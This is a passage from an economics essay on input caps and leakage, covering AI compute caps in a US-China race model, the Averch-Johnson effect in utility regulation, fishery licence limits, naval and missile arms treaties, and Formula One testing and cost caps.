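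The temptation to cheat is greater when the prize is large, the cap is tight, the input is cheap or strongly affects who wins, and the remaining contest is close. So by making the contest closer, a cap also makes cheating more attractive.

The leader has more reason to cheat on a common cap than the follower. With a cap of 5 units, the first extra dollar of compute adds $22.50 to the leader's expected winnings and $2.50 to the follower's, because the leader's dollar buys nine times as much. If either side could cheat undetected while the other complied and research stayed fixed, the leader would use about 74 units and gain about 22, while the follower would use about 12 units and gain less than 4. Inspectors would therefore have most reason to watch the side with cheap and plentiful compute, even if that side had proposed the cap.

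In a post describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the US should defend its compute advantage, partly through tighter chip export controls, and expects that doing so would give safety talks with China the best chance of success. The model gives little support to that expectation. A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to accept an equal cap, because it would lose more. It also shrinks the leader's gain from a proportional cut. The leader gains 5.7 from halving both sides' compute when its lead is 3.5 to 1, but only 4.2 when its lead is 14 to 1. A bigger lead might still improve the leader's bargaining position, but the model doesn't cover bargaining.

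### What the nine-to-one example leaves out

The model has two players, but the US is not a single player. If one American lab faces one Chinese lab at 3.5 to 1, the leader loses only 5 under a very tight cap, rather than 18.8. Leading American labs also compete with each other, presumably on more equal terms, and a cap on all of them would save each one money in that contest. A lab could therefore gain from a cap that its government would reject. Parrack also considers the possibility that China might pool its compute while the US could not, which would put the labs' ratio below 3.5.

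The model also leaves out accidents. Its payoffs consist only of winnings and spending, whereas an AI race can harm people outside it and delay the racers. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might slow the US little or not at all. In the example, the leader should accept a very tight cap if doing so would spare it more than 18.8 in expected losses, about a fifth of the value of the prize. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled race could end in catastrophe would easily expect losses that large.

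Spillovers reduce what the leader has to lose from a cap. In the model, one side's research helps only that side, but Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the US lead by stealing model weights, copying algorithmic secrets, or training its own models on the outputs of American ones (*distillation*). If the follower can copy most of what the leader's compute produces, the leader's real chance of winning without a cap is lower than 75%. The leader also has less reason to do research, because some of the benefit goes to its rival.

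The contest model also fixes the prize at 100 for both sides, but compute has uses outside the race. Parrack points out that if the two countries' AI models were equally good, the US could still run about nine times as many of them, in its economy and if necessary its military. If China put half its compute into R&D and a US lab matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. A leader can put the compute it gives up in the race to other uses, so a cap hurts it less than the contest model suggests. Good AI models may also be worth more to the side with more chips to run them on, which would make the two sides' stakes unequal.

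The standard contest with one input already favours the side with more at stake. Under the formulas in Caruso (2006), *Conflict and Conflict Management with Interdependent Instruments and Asymmetric Stakes*, if winning is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other, the first spends 22.2, the second spends 11.1, and the first wins two thirds of the time. Epstein and Hefeker (2003), in *Lobbying contests with alternative instruments*, find that a second instrument strengthens the side with the higher stake further and lowers total spending if the sides are unequal enough.

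Epstein and Hefeker use a different contest success function from Arbatskaya and Mialon, but the multiplicative formula gives the same pattern. With stakes of 100 and 50 and equal costs, the side with more at stake wins 59% of the time when each side has one input with an exponent of one half, and 67% when each has two such inputs. The second input lowers total spending if one stake is more than about eight times the other. A cap on one of two inputs therefore favours the side with less at stake, and it can raise total spending when the stakes are very unequal.

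## How does regulating one input distort the way a firm uses all of them?

Regulating one input changes the proportions in which a firm uses all its inputs, and usually makes the same result more expensive. A cap leads the firm to use relatively less of the regulated input. US states regulate most electricity companies by limiting the return they may earn on their capital, which leads them to use relatively more capital. Economists have studied this second effect since 1962, and their tests have produced conflicting results.

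### What a cap does to costs

An input's *marginal product* is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. A firm that uses inputs x and y produces at the lowest cost when

marginal product of x / marginal product of y = price of x / price of y

If the two ratios differed, the firm could move a dollar from one input to the other and get more output for the same money.

Suppose an architecture firm's strength is √(x·y), where x is its spending on scale models and y its spending on drawings, both in thousands of dollars. The ratio of marginal products is y/x, and both inputs have the same price, so the firm should spend equally on each. A strength of 12.5 then costs $25,000, with $12,500 spent on each input. If the client caps spending on models at $5,000, the firm must spend $31,250 on drawings to reach the same strength, because 5 × 31.25 = 12.5². The total rises to $36,250, an increase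 of 45%.

At the cap, one more dollar of models would replace $6.25 of drawings. The firm would choose this mix without a cap if models cost $6.25 a unit, so the cap acts like a hidden surcharge of $5.25 on each unit of models. A real tax of $5.25 a unit would produce the same mix and raise $26.25 for the government, whereas the cap raises nothing.

Unlike a tax, the hidden surcharge rises with the strength a firm wants, from $3 for a strength of 10 to $24 for a strength of 25. It also depends on how easily drawings replace models. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, reaching a strength of 12.5 under the cap costs 28.4, and with perfect substitutes it costs no more than before the cap. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of drawings can raise the firm's strength above 10.

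These figures hold strength fixed, but competitors choose how strong to be. In the raffle-like contest between two equal firms, each responds to this cap by reducing its strength to 7.9, which costs 17.5. The cheapest mix of inputs would give the same strength for 15.8. Each firm saves 7.5 because of the cap, but it would save 9.2 if it could use the cheapest mix to reach its new strength.

### The Averch-Johnson effect

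A utility such as an electricity company is often a monopoly, because one network can serve a town more cheaply than two. To keep prices down, a state commission lets it charge only enough to recover its operating costs and earn a limited return (s) on its capital, meaning its power plants, lines and other assets. The return that lenders and shareholders require is called the cost of capital (r). According to the lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, s is typically above r, because regulators cannot measure r exactly and a company that earns less than r cannot finance its investments.

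Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out how a profit-maximising monopoly responds. Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980), in *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, set out a later version of the argument. Let R be revenue, K capital in dollars, L labour (standing for all other inputs) and w the wage. The company's profit is

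profit = R − wL − rK

and the regulator requires that

(R − wL) / K ≤ s

Multiplying both sides by K and subtracting rK turns this into a limit on profit:

profit ≤ (s − r)·K

The limit rises with capital but not with labour. If s is 8% and r is 6.25%, the company may earn $1.75 more profit for every additional $100 of capital.

To find what the company does, let λ be the profit it would gain if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. When the limit binds, λ lies between 0 and 1. The company maximises

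R − wL − rK − λ·(R − wL − sK)

Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives R_L = w, where R_L is the revenue from one more unit of labour. The company therefore hires labour just as an unregulated firm would. The derivative with respect to K gives (1 − λ)·R_K = r − λs, or

R_K = r − (λ / (1 − λ))·(s − r)

The right-hand side is less than r, so the company keeps adding capital even when the next dollar of it earns less than it costs. Dividing this equation by R_L = w gives a ratio of marginal products below r/w, the ratio that minimises cost, so the company behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is.

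For a numerical case, suppose that output is √(K·L), the wage is 1, and the price falls by about 1% for every 3% increase in sales. Choosing the scale of demand to give round numbers, the results are:

| | Unregulated monopoly | Return limited to 8% | Cheapest way to produce 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 204.8 | 500 | 400 |
| Labour | 12.8 | 20 | 25 |
| Output | 51.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost, with capital at 6.25% | 25.6 | 51.25 | 50 |
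| Profit | 12.8 | 8.75 | – |

The regulated company acts as if capital cost 4% rather than 6.25%. It could save 1.25 by using 100 less capital and 5 more labour, but it doesn't, because its permitted profit would fall from 8.75 to 7. Customers are still much better off than under the unregulated monopoly, since they get almost twice the output at a lower price.

The distortion gets worse as the regulator brings s down towards r. The lecture notes list the belief that it fades among the common misunderstandings of the model. In the example, the company's costs are 0.6% above the minimum when s is 10%, 2.5% above when s is 8%, and 5.4% above when s is 6.5%. If s equals r, the company earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to prefer any particular mix of inputs.

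A cap and a limit on returns therefore distort a firm's choices in opposite directions, but both raise the cost of a given output. With the square-root formula, the percentage increase in cost depends only on how far the firm's mix is from the cheapest one, and it stays small unless the mix is far off. The utility uses about 1.6 times too much capital relative to labour and pays 2.5% extra. The architects who insist on a strength of 12.5 use 6.25 times too few models relative to drawings and pay 45% extra.

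The rule encourages the company to add capital because it limits a ratio, and adding capital loosens the limit by raising the denominator. Larsen and Dean's proposed ceiling on the share of an AI company's compute that goes to R&D also limits a ratio. Under a 20% ceiling, a company can add one chip for R&D for every four it adds to serve customers. It might therefore buy chips to serve customers even if those chips lose money. A fixed cap on training compute doesn't create this incentive.

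### Do utilities really use too much capital?

Most of the early tests used American power plants, which can burn less fuel per unit of electricity if the owner pays for better equipment. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, estimated how a plant's annual output depends on its construction cost and fuel use, then compared the ratio of marginal products to the ratio of prices. He rejected cost minimisation for 105 of 110 plants. Robert Spann estimated the multiplier λ directly, using plants from the early 1960s. He found it well above zero and concluded that the limit on returns distorted the companies' choices. Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, compared utilities under stricter and looser regulation. Where allowed returns were lower, costs were higher and capital made up a larger share of them, as the model predicts.

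McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, reconstructed the data behind these three studies and found a different problem in each. Courville measured capital by a plant's total cost, which mostly reflects its size. Larger plants are more fuel-efficient, but a company chooses a plant's size largely to meet peak demand. McKay found that construction cost per unit of capacity explained almost none of the differences in fuel efficiency between plants.

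Spann's result showed that the limit on returns was affecting the companies, but not that they used too much capital. Property and income taxes make capital more expensive, which encourages a company to use less of it. McKay calculated the value of λ at which the two effects would cancel out and could not reject it at the 1% level using Spann's data.

Petersen's comparison depended heavily on Texas, which had no statewide regulation at the time. Seven of the nine plants in his sample from states without such regulation were in Texas, and all seven burned only gas. Gas plants are cheaper to build than coal plants, so Petersen may have measured a difference in fuel rather than an effect of regulation. Utilities in Louisiana also overwhelmingly chose gas, although the state regulated them, so the choice probably depended more on local supplies than on regulation.

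Other studies found no effect. Czamanski and colleagues describe one by William Boyes, who used 60 plants that opened between 1957 and 1964 and included capital, labour, fuel and maintenance as inputs. He estimated the multiplier at 0.02, not significantly different from zero. John Fox studied 28 companies in 1967 and found that they behaved more like firms maximising revenue than like Averch and Johnson's monopolist. Czamanski and colleagues concluded that economists had reached no consensus.

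McKay's own test compared the cost of making a plant more efficient with the resulting savings on fuel. At the costs of capital that the other researchers had assumed, roughly 6 to 8%, he found some sign that utilities used too little capital and none that they used too much. But his estimates were imprecise, and the test could detect excess capital only if it was spent on fuel efficiency. It would have missed a utility that built a plant it didn't need, or chose coal over gas to enlarge its capital.

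The best recent evidence follows whole companies over time. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) uses US commissions' rate decisions for electricity and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022 to compare changes in a utility's allowed return on equity (the part of its capital that shareholders provide) with changes in its assets. An increase of one percentage point in the allowed return led to 3–4% more capital and no clear change in total operating costs. The 2026 version gives a range of 2–4% and says more cautiously that the higher return "corresponds to" the increase in capital.

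This is good evidence that utilities invest more when investment pays better, but it does not exactly fit Averch and Johnson's model, in which a *lower* allowed return leads to more capital as long as it stays above r. Raising s from 8% to 9% in the numerical case would cut the company's capital from 500 to about 395. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's result has the opposite sign from Petersen's, which matched the model's prediction. A likely explanation is that real utilities do not choose their investments and prices as freely as the model's monopolist does. They have to persuade a commission that each project is needed, and a higher return gives them more reason to try.

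The extra capital accounts for only a small part of what customers overpay. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that customers overpay by about $7 billion a year, of which roughly $6 billion comes from too high a return on the capital that utilities already have. They do not claim that utilities own too much capital overall, since other forces, such as difficulty in getting permits, discourage them from building.

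### Objections to the model

In the model, the regulator adjusts prices continuously. In practice, a commission sets them every few years, and a utility that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings until the next review. This *regulatory lag* gives the utility a reason to choose the cheapest mix of inputs. But utilities have some control over the lag, because they can usually decide when to ask for a review. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the gap between the allowed return and the interest rate on government bonds was 0.14 percentage points larger for each additional year between reviews. Utilities evidently wait longer when the existing terms suit them. Lag therefore weakens the Averch-Johnson effect but also helps to keep returns high.

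Another objection is that the effect depends on a gap between the allowed return, s, and the cost of capital, r, and there should be no gap. Czamanski and colleagues describe it as a generally accepted rule that commissions should try to set the two equal. The record since the 1990s suggests they have not succeeded. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central estimate is that allowed returns on equity have exceeded the cost of equity by 2 to 5 percentage points, and their most conservative benchmark still leaves a gap of 0.5 to 2 points.

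Managers may also want things other than profit. Crew and Kleindorfer, whose model Czamanski and colleagues explain, considered a utility whose managers value a large staff as well as profits. The company still uses too much capital, so this result doesn't require pure profit maximisation. But as the regulator lowers the allowed return, extra capital becomes less attractive relative to extra staff. More of the waste then goes into staff, which an audit of power plants alone would miss. Fox's revenue-maximising utilities challenge the result more seriously, because a company that doesn't care about profit has no reason to raise its profit limit.

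None of these objections carries over directly to a cap on quantity. The Averch-Johnson effect requires a gap between s and r, a regulator that adjusts prices to costs, and managers who want at least some profit. The hidden surcharge arises whenever a cap binds and the firm tries to reach its goal cheaply, whether that goal is profit, revenue or winning a race. The size of the surcharge is uncertain because it depends on how well the other inputs can replace the capped one.

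### When is the extra cost a bad thing?

For an electricity company, the distortion is simply a loss. Customers want the 100 units of electricity, and the extra 1.25 the company spends to produce them doesn't give anyone more electricity.

Contests are different because some of what competitors buy only gives them an advantage over each other. If the architects' client needs one good design and learns nothing from the additional drawings and models, most of the firms' spending is wasted. A cap that reduces each firm's spending from 25 to 17.5 is then a clear improvement, even though 1.7 of that is lost to an inefficient mix of inputs. If greater effort produces a better building, the fall in strength from 12.5 to 7.9 is also a loss, and it may outweigh the savings.

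A government that wants AI developers to advance more slowly, by contrast, wants progress to cost more. In the architects' contest, the next unit of strength costs 3.2 under the cap instead of 2, which partly discourages the firms from pursuing it. But the cap still wastes money, because an equal cut in both inputs would slow the firms just as much while each spent 1.7 less. A regulator might accept that waste if it could count only one of the inputs. The cap also raises the cost of AI capabilities for uses outside the race, such as medical research. Whether it is worth having depends on how much of the lost capability people would have valued for such uses, and how much would only have helped one developer get ahead of another.

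## What happened when fisheries and arms treaties limited one input?

When governments limited the number of fishing boats, battleships or missile launchers, fishers went on competing through better gear, navies through cruisers and nuclear powers through extra warheads. Some of this competition had started before the limits, so not all of it counts as leakage. Every estimate of leakage below depends on a guess about what would have happened without the limits.

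### Why boats race for fish

Fish in the sea belong to nobody until someone catches them. A regulator may set a total catch for the season, but if all boats share it, each boat's portion depends on its fishing power relative to everyone else's. This is roughly the raffle-like contest again, with the season's catch as the prize. If N equal boats compete for a catch worth v, the formula gives

total spending = v · (N − 1)/N

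If two boats competed, their owners would spend half the value of the catch, and if 5,000 competed, their owners would spend 99.98% of it. An open race leaves almost no *rent*, which is fisheries economists' term for what is left after paying for boats, crew, fuel and gear.

Limiting the number of boats hardly helps in this model. With 2,500 boats instead of 5,000, total spending is still 99.96% of the catch's value, because each remaining owner spends twice as much. Regulators have therefore also limited boats' length or tonnage, and the days they may fish. Whether that works depends on what else owners can buy. *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery* (Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart, 2011) models a fishery with limits on entry and season length. The rent that firms keep depends on the elasticity of substitution between restricted and unrestricted inputs,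 as it did for the architects.

### British Columbia's salmon licences

Canada's federal government limited the number of boats in British Columbia's salmon fishery from 1969. According to NiCHE's *Troubling the License* (2020), the government issued 5,870 "Class A" licences, one for each boat that had landed at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in 1967 or 1968. Boats with smaller catches got "Class B" licences, which expired when the boat was retired.

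This left owners free to increase the fishing power of each boat, a practice economists call *capital stuffing*. In 1971 the government limited boats' tonnage as well, and *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries* (Dupont 1989) describes the rest of the decade as a series of new rules and efforts to get round them. Speaking more generally, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when the fisheries department limited licences or boat length, people built "bigger faster stronger vessels and better nets" (openparliament.ca).

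How far owners could replace tonnage with other inputs depended on the type of boat. Dupont estimated this in *Input Controls in a Fishery* (1990), using a survey of boats in the 1982 season. On seine boats, which catch salmon in large nets and carry four to seven people, 10% less tonnage went with about 4% more gear, 3% less fuel and almost no change in labour. Gear was a substitute for tonnage, and fuel was a complement. On boats that combined gillnets with trolling lines, 10% less tonnage went with about 5% less labour, 6% less fuel and probably less gear. The tonnage limit therefore reduced spending on other inputs on those boats, which is the negative leakage that theory predicts for complements.

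Troll-only boats behaved like the seiners, and gillnet-only boats behaved like the combination boats. Dupont concluded that the tonnage limit had been moderately successful for the gillnet and combination boats, but those boats landed only 38% of the catch. The estimates are rough because she had data on just 21 seine boats and the gear figure for those boats is significant only at the 10% level.

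Dupont's earlier paper put a price on the result. It compares the fleet's actual rent in 1982 with the rent from three better-designed fleets, in millions of Canadian dollars:

| Fleet | Rent |
|---|---|
| Actual fleet of 4,528 boats | −38.7 |
| Without 1,004 surplus boats | 14.1 |
| Also with the best tonnage for each type of boat | 35.5 |
| Seine boats only, with the best tonnage | 69.4 |

The whole catch sold for $164.9 million, so the best of these fleets would have kept 42% of the catch's value. Correcting the boats' tonnage accounts for $21.4 million of the $108.1 million difference between the first row and the last, or about a fifth. Even that overstates the cost of the tonnage limit, because about half of the $21.4 million comes from seine and gillnet boats, which were on average larger than Dupont's estimated optimum and so were not held back by a limit on size. She also could not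 statistically reject the possibility that every type of boat already had the right tonnage.

Dupont concluded that regulators had worried too much about input substitution and too little about too many boats of the wrong types. But her estimate of the gain from removing surplus boats is probably too high, because she assumes that the remaining owners would not race harder for the fish the others left behind. In the raffle model, they would race harder, and most of the gain would disappear.

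### Technological creep

A limit on the number of boats also weakens over time because boats get better at catching fish. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly combined more than 50 studies in 2019 and found that fishing power grows by about 2% a year. Palomares told the UBC Institute for the Oceans and Fisheries that ten boats today will fish like twenty a generation later. The review *Technological development in fisheries management* gives a higher average, 3.2% a year, from better electronics, engines, nets and deck equipment. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) warn in *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep* against assuming too low a rate over long periods.

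If each boat's fishing power grows by 2% a year, a fleet cut in half regains its old fishing power in 35 years. At 3.2%, it does so in 22. The salmon fleet shrank by about 23% between the licensing of 1969 and the 1982 season. If its boats improved at 2% a year, its total fishing power in 1982 was almost the same as in 1969. At 3.2%, it was 16% higher. These rates are worldwide averages rather than measurements of British Columbia's boats, but they suggest that better technology could have offset the entire reduction.

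Most of that improvement is not leakage, because owners would have bought sonar and stronger engines without any limit on licences. Fleets without such limits improve too. The distinction matters for measuring what the limit caused, but much less for protecting fish. Whatever caused the improvement, the regulator would have to tighten the limit every year to keep fishing power constant. A fixed ceiling on the compute in a training run has the same weakness.

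### Limiting the catch instead

An individual quota gives each boat a fixed share of the season's total catch. Owners can fish their share when they like, and under many schemes they can sell it. A faster boat or a second net no longer takes fish from anyone else, so it is worth buying only if it makes fishing cheaper or the fish more valuable.

Regulators began limiting licences in British Columbia's halibut fishery in 1979 and tried to hold down the catch by shortening the season. Crews fished faster, and the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990. Individual quotas began in 1991, and the season soon lasted about eight months. Crews no longer had to go out in bad weather or land the whole year's catch in one week.

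Under quotas, an owner can still cheat by throwing back less valuable fish or hiding part of the catch, so the regulator has to inspect landings rather than measure boats. Owners also need time to sell surplus boats, and the first allocation of quotas decides who gets a valuable asset. For salmon, Dupont recommended either quotas or a tax on landed fish, and expected political resistance to both. The nearest equivalent to a quota in AI would be a limit on what models can do instead of on the compute used to produce them.

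### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were about to race to build *capital ships*, meaning battleships and the faster but more lightly armoured battle cruisers. The United States was building 13 of these ships, and Japan planned a front line of 16. The British government reluctantly expected to build between 8 and 12 in response. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) collects essays on how the three countries avoided this race.

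The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most of this. It allowed the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan about 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of ships, old and new, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships because negotiators argued too bitterly to agree on a total, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). They agreed only that each ship could displace no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns of no more than 8 inches, a standard based on an existing British class. This limit quickly became the normal size. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) criticized navies for wanting these ships because they were the most powerful the treaty allowed and because other navies had them.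 It counted seven battle cruisers in the world and ten times as many "treaty cruisers", a type that had barely existed ten years earlier.

If all 70 or so treaty cruisers displaced the full 10,000 tons, navies put about 700,000 tons into them, equal to 44% of the tonnage they scrapped. This is a crude measure of leakage. It is too high because navies would have built some of the cruisers anyway, but also too low because many of the scrapped ships were obsolete and the count leaves out submarines.

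Navies recovered much less in fighting power. The 1931 writer thought a treaty cruiser could not survive contact with a line of battleships and was no better than a cheaper cruiser at most other tasks. He also blamed the treaty for raising naval spending "all along the line", but his own account makes that doubtful, because he says battle cruisers and light cruisers were already "making a joke of national budgets" before the conference.

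The treaty permitted some modernisation of the existing battleships it capped, and the United States and Japan used this allowance to make theirs considerably more powerful. Britain did not do the same and complained that the Americans were breaking the rules.

Historians disagree about how much of the cruiser competition the treaty caused. John Maurer, in his essay in the 1994 collection, sees considerable merit in the argument that the treaty redirected the race. Japan and France had to accept smaller battle fleets than Britain and the United States, and both tried to compensate with cruisers and submarines. But designers were already competing to build bigger light cruisers before 1922. Apart from the treaty, Britain also wanted many cruisers to protect trade routes across its empire. At the failed Geneva conference of 1927, it asked for 70 (Naval Gazing, 2019), while the United States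 proposed a limit of about 250,000 tons.

Scholars also disagree about whether the treaty prevented a battleship race. Maurer reports Bruce Berkowitz's view that voters would not have paid for one, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. In that case there was little battleship money to redirect, and the cruisers were not leakage. Maurer thinks the race was a real danger. President Harding had told a journalist that the United States would enter the race if the other powers refused to agree, and British leaders feared a repeat of their pre-war rivalry with Germany. Maurer's case seems stronger, since three governments already had ships under construction or approved plans to build them. But his evidence concerns what leaders intended in 1921, and their parliaments might have stopped paying by 1925.

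The powers limited cruisers too in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. This closed the largest gap eight years after it opened, but the agreement did not last. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* attributes the breakdown partly to Japan's growing dissatisfaction with its share.

### Missile launchers and warheads

The political scientist Hedley Bull used the naval treaties to warn American and Soviet negotiators that a limit on long-range missiles alone could also have unintended effects. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Interim Agreement, part of SALT I. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement froze land-based missile silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It limited submarine launch tubes to 710 and 950, with some room to exchange old launchers for new ones. It did not limit bombers or the number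 of warheads on each missile.

By then engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These *MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) let a country add warheads without adding launchers. The counts below come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, and cover missiles on land and in submarines at the end of each year.

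| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| US launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| US warheads on them | 4,028 | 7,232 |
| Soviet launchers | 2,050 | 2,391 |
| Soviet warheads on them | 2,005 | 6,003 |

The two sides' launchers increased by 9% over these seven years and their warheads by 119%. The Soviet figures are Western estimates, but *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) later revised the Soviet totals, including bombers, by no more than about 2% for either year.

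The freeze probably did not cause the American part of this growth, which was well under way before the agreement. The United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967, so the freeze did not free up any effort to spend on something else. Its first land-based missile with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with them went on patrol in March 1971. The number of American missile warheads rose by 1,208 in 1971, 920 in 1972 and 1,352 in 1973, and then by only about 310 a year until 1979.

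The freeze may have affected the Soviet Union more. FAS's *SALT 1* says that it was adding some 200 land-based missiles a year during the negotiations. At that rate it would have built another 1,400 by 1979. The average Soviet land-based missile carried three warheads by then, so these would have added 4,200 warheads to the 6,000 it had. But the build-up may have been ending anyway. Norris and colleagues count 308 Soviet additions in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972. The freeze therefore prevented between almost no Soviet warheads and about 4,200.

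The number of warheads is the number of launchers multiplied by the average number of warheads on each. If this works like the multiplicative contest, where a cap causes no leakage, both sides would have installed MIRVs even without the freeze, and the freeze still kept the total lower than it would otherwise have been. In that case, the tripling of Soviet warheads does not show that the limit failed completely.

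Forecasts made at the time were also unreliable. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections put the number of Soviet warheads on land-based missiles as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Norris and colleagues count about 6,400 for 1985.

Participants' accounts also suggest that MIRVs would have come without the freeze. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that President Johnson had decided to proceed with them and that the Nixon administration made the decision irrevocable. The administration had money for no other new offensive programme, and it doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. Krepon adds in *Why MIRV?* that MIRVs began as a hedge against missile defences, since several warheads are harder to shoot down than one. Another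 SALT I accord, signed at the same time as the freeze, removed much of that original purpose by strictly limiting missile defences, but the United States went on installing MIRVs.

Kissinger also wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. But the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote in a memoir quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009) that the Americans made little effort to discuss the subject, because by 1970 they had MIRVs ready and the Soviets had not begun testing them. According to the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, each side proposed a ban that suited itself. The American version would have let the United States keep producing MIRVs it had already tested, while the Soviet version would have let the Soviet Union go on testing.

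A ban on further flight tests was feasible. Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that the United States could have monitored one without inspectors on Soviet soil, and that an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration so. The negotiators thus left warheads out mainly because the side that was ahead wanted to keep its lead. The lead did not last, and the Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* says that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRVs and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Competitors who negotiate their own limit are likely to leave out the input in which they expect to win, so later competition in that input is poor evidence of leakage.

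## What have spending and testing caps done in Formula One and team sports?

Formula One's early limits each restricted one way of developing a car, and teams moved money into others. Since 2021 the sport has capped most of what a team spends. Teams have largely complied, but researchers have not clearly shown that the cap made the racing closer. Where leagues capped only players' pay, clubs spent more on coaches and facilities, and some clubs paid players through sponsors.

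### From the track to the factory

Formula One teams design and build their own cars, so they compete through engineering as well as driving. They used to test new parts by driving them round a circuit. According to Straw's *Does F1 still need in-season testing?*, this testing peaked in 2006, when 61 drivers covered well over 400,000 km. That is about 36,000 km for each of the 11 teams, or nearly 120 Grand Prix distances, in a season with 18 races.

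From 2009, Formula One banned testing during the season to save money. Two months before the first race under the ban, Saward (2009) wrote in *Formula 1's virtual reality* that, for the big teams, the competition had moved from the tracks to the factories. Their factories had wind tunnels with moving floors, engine test benches, and rigs that shake a stationary car as a track would.

That month Ferrari's team principal, Stefano Domenicali, said that the team's budget was lower than in the past but that it would invest in more simulation technology, according to *The importance of simulation in F1* (2009). Taken at face value, this means leakage was above zero and below 100%. His statement is weak evidence, because the teams had agreed on other savings at the same time and the financial crisis had just driven Honda out of the sport.

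The ban did not stop cars from improving. The New Economy's *Winning formula* reported a few seasons later that they were cornering faster than when track testing was nearly unlimited. Tyres and car-design rules had also changed, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the new methods. According to the article, the ban probably had not helped poorer teams, since a state-of-the-art wind tunnel could cost $40 million to set up.

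Virgin Racing, a small new team, tried to do without a wind tunnel. It designed its car using only *computational fluid dynamics* (CFD), which simulates airflow around the car on a computer. The team later gave up and arranged to use McLaren's wind tunnel. Simulation and wind tunnels together could replace much of the track testing, but CFD could not replace the wind tunnel at that time. A team's options under a cap therefore depended on whether a next best input existed and whether the team could afford it.

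### Rationing wind tunnels and computing

Teams next agreed among themselves to restrict wind-tunnel time and CFD, and the FIA, which governs the sport, later wrote similar limits into its rules. For several years the two inputs shared one allowance, so the more hours a team ran its wind tunnel, the less computing power it could use for CFD. This is probably the closest any sport has come to a compute cap. A shared allowance stops a team from escaping a limit on one input by using more of the other, but the regulator has to choose an exchange rate between them. If CFD improves faster than wind tunnels, the old rate will allow too much CFD.

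Until 2021 every team had the same testing allowance. That year, according to Formula 1's website, the sport began to give successful teams less testing and weaker teams more. Since 2022 the champion has received 70% of the standard allowance and the tenth-placed team 115%.

The multiplicative formula gives a rough estimate of the sliding scale's effect. Suppose one team has a 75% chance of beating another when both may do the same amount of testing, and testing has an exponent of one half. The sliding scale would lower that chance to about 70%. Because the contest is closer, both teams would spend about 12% more on every input that isn't limited. A league that handicaps its leaders to save money may therefore need to limit the other inputs as well.

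Formula One has gradually restricted more of the inputs teams use to compete. FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026) restrict the use of wind tunnels, computational fluid dynamics and engine test benches, and require factories to shut down for set periods. The shutdowns limit working time, which is about the only input a team could otherwise increase without buying equipment.

The FIA has also considered banning wind tunnels from 2030. Parkes and Gale, in *Why F1 ban on wind tunnels won't help budget cap*, report that Otmar Szafnauer, who then ran the Aston Martin team, did not believe this would cut costs. One would expect that under a cap on total spending, because a team already at the cap would spend the money saved on other inputs. The ban would still change what the team buys and how quickly its car improves.

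### A cap on most of the budget

The *cost cap* of 2021 was a different kind of limit. It covers a team's spending on developing, building, testing and racing its cars, and leaves the team to decide how to divide the money. Formula One History's *F1 Cost Cap* says that the sport first planned to set it at $175 million. Barretto (2026), in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*, gives the levels it actually chose, along with those of a separate cap for companies that make engines:

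| Season | Cap per team | Cap per engine maker |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 million | none |
| 2022 | $140 million | none |
| 2023–2025 | $135 million plus inflation | $95 million plus inflation |
| 2026 | $215 million | $190 million |

The headline cap rose by more than half in 2026, mostly because the accounting rules changed. The FIA abolished a separate limit of $36 million over four years for equipment and other investments, and now counts the equipment's yearly loss in value towards the main cap. Teams must also count the full cost of employees who spend any time on Formula One, which they used to divide between the racing team and other projects. Barretto describes the overall effect as roughly neutral.

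The cap leaves out some of the most important spending. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) list 27 kinds of excluded cost, including the drivers' pay, the pay of the three other best-paid people, marketing, property, income tax, and staff bonuses up to a limit. Federico Lodi, who runs the FIA's financial regulation, told RacingNews365 that the FIA would have preferred five or six exclusions but had to make concessions.

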